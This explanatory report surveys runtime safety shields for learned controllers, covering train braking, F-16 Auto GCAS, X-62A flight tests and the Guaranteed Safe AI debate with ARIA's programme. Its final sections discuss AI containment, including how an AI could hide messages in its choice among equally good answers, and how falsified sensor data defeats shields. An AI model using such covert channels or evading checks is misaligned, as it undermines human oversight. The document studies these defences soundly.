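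When only the train's position is uncertain, the surplus has the same effect as subtracting ε from the margin. At 20 m/s with an estimated 350 m left and α = 0.1, the acceleration limit was −0.4 m/s². If that estimate can be off by up to 10 m, the limit drops to −0.44 m/s².

In the train example, the method can fail when the estimated margin is below 10 m. Even full braking then does not satisfy the condition, although it is still the right action. Dean and colleagues note that designers often add a slack variable, which lets the software violate the condition, with a large penalty, when no command can meet it. The theorem does not cover the resulting commands, so their safety needs a separate argument.

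The theorem also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. This assumption fails when the camera's lens is dirty or when two stretches of track look identical.

The bound ε remains the weak point. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) still assumes ε is known, either from the properties of the estimator or from verification tools. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) objects that such methods rely on one fixed worst-case bound, while the errors of a vision network depend on its training data and grow when conditions change. The objection to a fixed bound does not quite apply to Dean and colleagues, whose ε may vary with the measurement, but someone still has to establish a valid ε for each image.

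### Learning from images under a dL-based check

Most earlier experiments with provably safe learning read the positions of obstacles from inside the simulator. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) takes them from images instead. A neural object detector finds the safety-relevant objects, and a controller monitor derived from a dL proof checks each proposed action against the detected positions. If the monitor rejects the action, the software picks a safe one at random.

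The learner, PPO, receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the detector does not recognize. Engineers therefore only have to train the detector on objects that matter for safety. The researchers generated the training examples from one picture of each object and one background, pasting the objects in random places.

They compared the method with plain PPO in four simulated environments. Their method had no violations in any of them.

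| Environment | Violations in training, plain PPO | Reward, plain PPO | Reward, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X symbols and avoiding O symbols | 7,500 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The last environment rewards unsafe behaviour, because hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent earns points for clearing up. The check blocked these collisions and did not lower the reward.

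The safety theorem of Hunt and colleagues assumes that every detected position lies within a known distance ε of the true one, and the dL model includes that error. They do not prove this bound for their detector, and it does not cover obstacles that the detector misses entirely. The images were also simple, with objects of constant size, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that the shield would be safe with a camera on a real vehicle in rain.

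Proving such a limit for a real camera would require a precise statement of what the network should output for every possible image. Fulton and colleagues consider this difficult in general and suggest starting with narrower properties, such as object permanence (a stop sign in one frame should not vanish in the next). The tools they review cannot prove even that. Tools for physical systems model change over time but typically work with 10 to 15 equations, while tools for image networks handle many more variables but do not model time.

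### Statistical bounds from conformal prediction

When engineers cannot prove a bound on the error, they can use *conformal prediction* to calculate one from recorded errors. The next error will stay within this bound with a chosen probability, and the method does not assume any particular noise distribution.

Suppose engineers record 99 train runs with both the camera and an accurate reference system, and note the largest position error in each run. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 10 m, the largest error in the next run will be at most 10 m with probability at least 95%. This requires only that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new run could equally well have been any of the recorded ones.

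Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use this procedure to shield a system with a Hamilton-Jacobi value function. They treat each run as one sample, so errors within a run may depend on each other. They record errors only at the sampling times, so they add an allowance for how much the error can grow between those times. The shield then requires every state within the resulting distance of the estimate to be safe, which in effect enlarges each obstacle. The guarantee covers a run of fixed length.

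Certifying a low error probability takes a lot of data. With M runs, the lowest error probability the method can certify is 1/(M + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 runs with a reference system.

The probability is also an average over all runs. Suppose 4% of the recorded runs took place in fog, and the camera was off by more than 10 m in all of those runs but never in clear weather. The 95% limit would still be correct, but it would fail in every foggy run. If the railway then used the camera on a line where half the runs are foggy, the limit would fail in half of all runs there.

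Once engineers build the 10 m limit into the shield, the train brakes at different places, so the camera sees different images from those in the recordings. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, ran into this problem with a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway. Their network outputs a set of possible positions and headings, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe for all of them. They collected the calibration images by placing the robot at random, but a shielded robot visits some positions far more often than others. They propose collecting new data under the shield and recalibrating, but they leave the resulting guarantee to future work.

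Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the error bound as new errors arrive. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), it generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control when conditions may change arbitrarily. The paper's method limits how much each controller update can change the data and enlarges the error bound to account for that change. It handles changes caused by the controller, which engineers can influence, but not external changes such as fog.

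### Error rates for each state

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids the dependence on the controller in another way, by estimating how often the network gives each possible output for each true state. The network misreads images taken near the edge of the taxiway at the same rate even when a new controller changes how often the aircraft is there.

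The shield uses a confidence interval for each of these rates. It tracks every probability distribution over states that fits both the intervals and the observations so far. It allows an action only if, under all of these distributions, the action is safe with at least a chosen probability β. Tracking all of them requires far more computation than tracking a single estimate, and was impractical for the two largest of the four test systems.

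Each episode of the taxiing task lasted 20 steps. It could fail, get stuck because the shield blocked every action, or finish safely. The table gives the results at each shield's safest setting.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the current reading | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Tracks one best estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Tracks everything within the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

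The shield of Carr and colleagues found no safe starting point and blocked almost every run immediately. It treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with 49%, so a neural network that occasionally confuses distant positions leaves it with too many possible states. In a separate test with different perception data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%.

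An aircraft that gets stuck on a taxiway can wait for a human, but a failure rate of 25.5% in 20 steps is far too high for real use. The guarantee is even weaker, since β = 0.95 ensures only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps (0.95²⁰). A 99% chance would require β = 0.9995, and with a network this unreliable, the shield would rarely allow any action at that level. On a pole-balancing task where the readings almost determined the state, every shield that could run finished safely in 97 to 99% of runs, so the quality of perception mattered more than the choice of shield.

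The intervals protect against changed conditions only if the new error rates still lie inside them. Scarbro and Mangal tested this by searching for the most harmful rates within the intervals. With the shield that accounts for every rate in the intervals, failures rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%.

The confidence interval for a network's error rate narrows as engineers test more images, even if those images don't cover more kinds of weather. If the network misreads 5 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. With 500 errors in 10,000 images, it runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. If fog raises the true rate to 8%, only the first interval still contains it. Engineers who expect fog have to collect images in fog or deliberately widen the intervals.

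### Falsified sensor data

An attacker who can falsify the position signal can cause the same 10 m overrun as a faulty sensor, or a much longer one, without tampering with the shield. The model monitor does not reliably prevent this, because it accepts false readings that are consistent with the equations of motion.

Statistical bounds give no guarantee against an attacker, because conformal prediction requires the new run to resemble the recorded ones and an attacker can make it differ. Worst-case bounds still apply if the attacker's influence is limited. The inequality of Dean and colleagues depends only on the size of the error, so it holds against an attacker who cannot shift the estimate by more than ε. The guarantee of Carr and colleagues' set-based shield holds as long as the attacker can produce only observations that the model allows in the true state.

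Redundant sensors can enforce such a limit. Suppose a train has three position sensors, each accurate to 1 m, and an attacker can falsify one. The middle reading is always within 1 m of the true position, because it either comes from an uncompromised sensor or lies between two accurate readings. Control theorists study the general problem as *secure state estimation*. For a linear system with known dynamics and noise-free sensors, a computer can recover the state despite q falsified sensors exactly when the remaining sensors would still determine the state after the removal of any 2q. If each sensor alone determines the state, recovery is therefore possible only when the attacker controls fewer than half of them.

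The train needs only one uncompromised position sensor, because its estimate has to be safe but not accurate. The shield always uses the reading closest to the stopping point and adds 1 m, so an attacker can halt the train but cannot make it overrun. A drone between two walls needs an accurate estimate, since an error in either direction is dangerous.

Both arguments assume that the attacker cannot reach all the sensors at once. Three receivers that rely on the same satellite signal count as one sensor, so a wheel counter adds more protection than a fourth receiver. The stopping point also needs protection, because it reaches the train as a message from the scheduler. Cryptographic authentication prevents forgery as long as the attacker does not have the keys.

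Verification tools can sometimes prove that no small change to the pixels of a given image alters a network's output. Fulton and colleagues note that work on verifying image networks has concentrated on this property, and Hunt and colleagues name the robustness of their detector as a next step. Such a proof covers only slight changes to images that have been checked, so it does not cover a person who changes the scene in front of the camera.

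## Deciding whether a shielded system is safe enough to use

Before the train carries passengers, an assessor must accept or reject it. The assessor receives a proof, a program, a trained network and a set of test results. The assessor mostly checks the proof's assumptions and whether the proof applies to the actual machine.

Suppose the engineers have allowed for some brake weakness. The brakes normally deliver 0.8 m/s², and the shield assumes 0.72 m/s².

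### The acceptance checks

The assessor starts by listing every assumption of the proof with the evidence for each, and should treat any assumption without evidence as false. Most of the assumptions are in the dL model: the equations, the constants, the conditions in Init and those after an & sign. Others are not in the formula. The sensors must be as accurate as the engineers claim, the scheduler must send the right stopping point, and the network must be able to reach the brakes only through the shield.

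Evidence can also be too weak for the claim. The proof assumes that the brakes always reach a deceleration of 0.72 m/s². If 300 test stops in bad weather all reach it, the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such stops fall short. On a railway with 10,000 station stops a day, that could mean up to about 100 stops. The assessor should therefore also ask for a physical reason to expect that the train will always slow down fast enough, such as a second brake that does not depend on the grip between wheel and rail.

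The assessor next checks that the train is running the verified program. This means rerunning the proof checker, rebuilding the program from the verified source with the verified compiler, and comparing the result with the file on the train's computer. The constants need a separate test because the proof holds for any positive braking rate, including a mistyped one. With the correct rate of 0.72 m/s², the shield must allow full power at 20 m/s with 313 m left and refuse it with 312 m left. If 0.8 m/s² were entered by mistake, the shield would allow full power at both distances.

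The assessor then replaces the neural network with a controller that drives badly. The proof covers every controller, so there should be no overruns in a simulator that matches the model. Even one overrun means that the model, the code or the wiring has a fault.

Random commands are a weak version of this test. Accelerations drawn uniformly between −0.8 and 0.5 m/s² average −0.15 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s typically slows almost to a stop within about 1.3 km, and the shield is barely tested at high speed. A hostile controller that proposes the highest acceleration the monitor will accept is better, because it keeps the train at the edge of the envelope. It should also sometimes reply late, return something that isn't a number, or not reply at all.

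The assessor keeps the hostile controller driving and increases the difference between the simulator and the model until the train overruns. Varying one error at a time overstates how much error the train can tolerate. Suppose a fault delays the shield's next command while the train is under full power. At 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 0.8 m/s², the train can tolerate an extra delay of 0.87 seconds. With 0.76 m/s² it can tolerate 0.45 seconds, and with 0.72 m/s² none. At 10 m/s, it can tolerate only 0.44 seconds even with 0.8 m/s². The assessor should record the margin for such combinations and compare it with the largest errors seen on real trains.

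Once the train is in trial service, logs of interventions, alarms and the smallest margin on each trip can reveal problems before an overrun occurs. If the lowest braking rate in the log falls from 0.80 to 0.76 m/s² within a year, the braking assumption still holds, but at that pace it will fail in about a year. If interventions become more frequent although nobody has changed the network, the cause is probably a change in the train or the line.

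Before service begins, the assessor should also set the conditions for withdrawing the guarantee, since the pressure to keep running will be strong once a timetable depends on the train. New brake parts, a steeper line or any change to the shield's code should suspend the guarantee until engineers have repeated the affected checks. Retraining the network does not affect the proof, but it makes the old intervention record useless. The assessor must specify what takes over when the guarantee is suspended or withdrawn, for example a human driver with a lower speed limit.

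| Check | Evidence for the train | Reject or suspend if |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Brake tests on wet and leaf-covered rails, measured cycle times, surveyed slopes | An assumption has no evidence |
| Code | Rechecked proof, identical program file, correct answers at 312 and 313 m | A file or an answer differs |
| Bad driver | Simulated approaches at all speeds under a hostile controller | The train overruns once |
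| Model error | Combinations of weak brakes and delay at which the train overruns | Real trains have shown errors that large |
| Operation | Interventions, alarms, braking rates and margins for every trip | An alarm has no explanation |
| Withdrawal | Written conditions, and a named person who can stop the train | Nobody has that authority |

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Since 2014, F-16 fighters have flown with a runtime safety system that can take control from the human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. It continually predicts the aircraft's path. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the instant the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5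 G until it is clear of the ground. The pilot corresponds to the learned controller in a shielded system, and the pull-up is the fallback.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one such rescue. The system took over while an instructor was shouting over the radio for the other pilot to recover, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that such rescues had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019.

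The public evidence for Auto GCAS comes from testing and service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a test campaign of 141 flight hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 500 (at 95% confidence). Rescues in service show that the system is worth having, but working out how often it fails would also require a count of the crashes it should have prevented. It is unclear whether anyone has formally proved any part of the system correct.

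Auto GCAS also contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. Its record therefore supports the architecture but doesn't show how a learned controller would behave inside it. A network might constantly operate at the edge of the envelope, which a pilot reaches only by accident.

An assessor should also treat false alarms as a safety matter, since people may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* warns that premature interventions disrupt pilots and make them lose trust in the system.

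### Learned controllers and barrier functions on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Learned agents have flown it in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that another team trained a neural network for live flight within six months. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report of the aircraft evading a simulated missile with AI on board, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes a later experiment in AI control of several sensors and aircraft. These flights show that such software can fly a fighter, but it is less clear what limited its commands and whether anyone had proved those limits sound.

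*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of flights using Guardrails, a barrier-function shield that did have a theorem supporting it. Instead of searching for a valid barrier function, Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state. The state counts as safe if, within a fixed time, the manoeuvre reaches a small set of states already known to be safe without breaking any limit. For the train, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the known safe states are those in which the train is standing short of the stopping point. Braking from 20 m/s at 0.8 m/s² takes 25 seconds, so a 10-second simulation would reject that state however much track was left.

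By the theorem, the backup manoeuvre keeps the system inside the resulting safe set forever, provided that the model is right and the small set is safe. Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup command before the system reaches the edge of that set, and gives the backup more weight as the system gets closer. On the train, an equal blend of full power and full braking would give an acceleration of −0.15 m/s².

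Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with virtual fences and limits on G-forces and altitude. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, as in the hostile-controller check, and Guardrails enforced them every time. Fourteen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so the flights mainly show that the method works on a full-size aircraft whose dynamics no model captures exactly.

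The pilot in those flights was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a shield with a learned controller, but only in simulation. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A toward another aircraft, and a barrier-function shield had to steer it away. The researchers derived the shield from a simple model and tested it on a more detailed one based on flight-test data. The formal guarantee covers only the simple model, so the case for the shield's safety on the detailed model rests on testing.

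### The ASTM standard and the regulators

The standards body ASTM covers this architecture in F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), describes how applicants can give a civil aviation authority evidence that a runtime system keeps a complex function within safe limits. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time.

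This arrangement suits learned controllers because the scope of the ASTM standard allows a complex function that was not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The runtime assurance components must still meet whatever level a safety assessment sets. On the train, the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them would need strict assurance, though not necessarily a formal proof. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which places a learned component inside this architecture, lists formal verification only as the ideal.

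*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until people can prove enough about neural networks directly. An author from the US Federal Aviation Administration also contributed to the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the thinking behind a revision of F3269.

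None of this amounts to a regulator's approval. It is unclear how aviation, rail and road regulators viewed learned components bounded by verified ones in 2026. The train's assessor should therefore ask the rail authority early whether it would accept such a safety case, and not assume that an aviation standard applies to rail.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar pattern for AI systems far more general than a train controller. As Nora Ammann summarizes it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a verifier would use a mathematical model of the world to check a powerful AI system's outputs against a safety specification before they could affect the world. The verifier, specification and world model correspond to the shield's check, the safety requirement and the model of the plant, but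 the world model might have to describe a power grid or the effects of a DNA sequence.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proofs did not address the rest.

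Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are much harder to model than a landing. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

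Ammann replies that the model does not have to be exact. It can leave much unspecified as long as it includes everything that could actually happen, just as the train's model can assume 0.72 m/s² without knowing the actual braking rate. She argues that checking every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting any sequence that might let the virus in, would be enough to rule out infection. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that a full defence based on it is not yet possible.

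This answers the demand for a perfect simulation, but it leaves open whether anyone can write a model that is broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Railway engineers can list the forces on a train and bound each one, but no such list exists for DNA. A check on how viruses enter cells would miss sequences inserted into human cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson himself mentions. Ammann's example of a successful abstraction, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, has the same gap. The simulated bat was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she concedes that its error has no certified bound.

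She would add a runtime monitor that switches to a backup when observations depart from the model, and would let a system run only for a limited time before verifying it again. Contrary to one reader of her reply, monitoring is useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the model behind the guarantee may be wrong. But a monitor helps only if the backup can still limit the harm, as it can by stopping a train but not after a virus has been released.

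The two sides also disagree about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé rightly replies that the specification may contain probabilities, in which case the proof would establish a limit on the risk.

The harder objection concerns scope. Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The same reader complained that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible and the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann does want to contain systems that could manipulate their users. She proposes accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI system could then either give that answer or decline, so it could not hide a message in its choice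 of answer. But many useful tasks have more than one good answer, and an AI system that picks one of 1,024 equally good timetables can pass on ten bits of information. Ammann would permit a limited amount of such freedom, but it is unclear how much valuable work could be done within that limit.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings. The programme has since moved away from physical systems.

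Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. He explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to verification tools. It later dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, but its *Safeguarded AI* page says the existing projects will run to completion.

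Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that a second reason for the change was that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs, and is applying them to cybersecurity first. ARIA has chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million.

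Critics and advocates disagree least about software, because a program is already a system of symbols. Ammann points to an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. Her thesis still names a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup as a possible later use, but ARIA's programme ends in 2027, and another call for applications is undecided. ARIA abandoned the physical applications, but not because shields had failed. Without another call, the programme is less likely to produce a physical demonstration that could test Dickson's objection.
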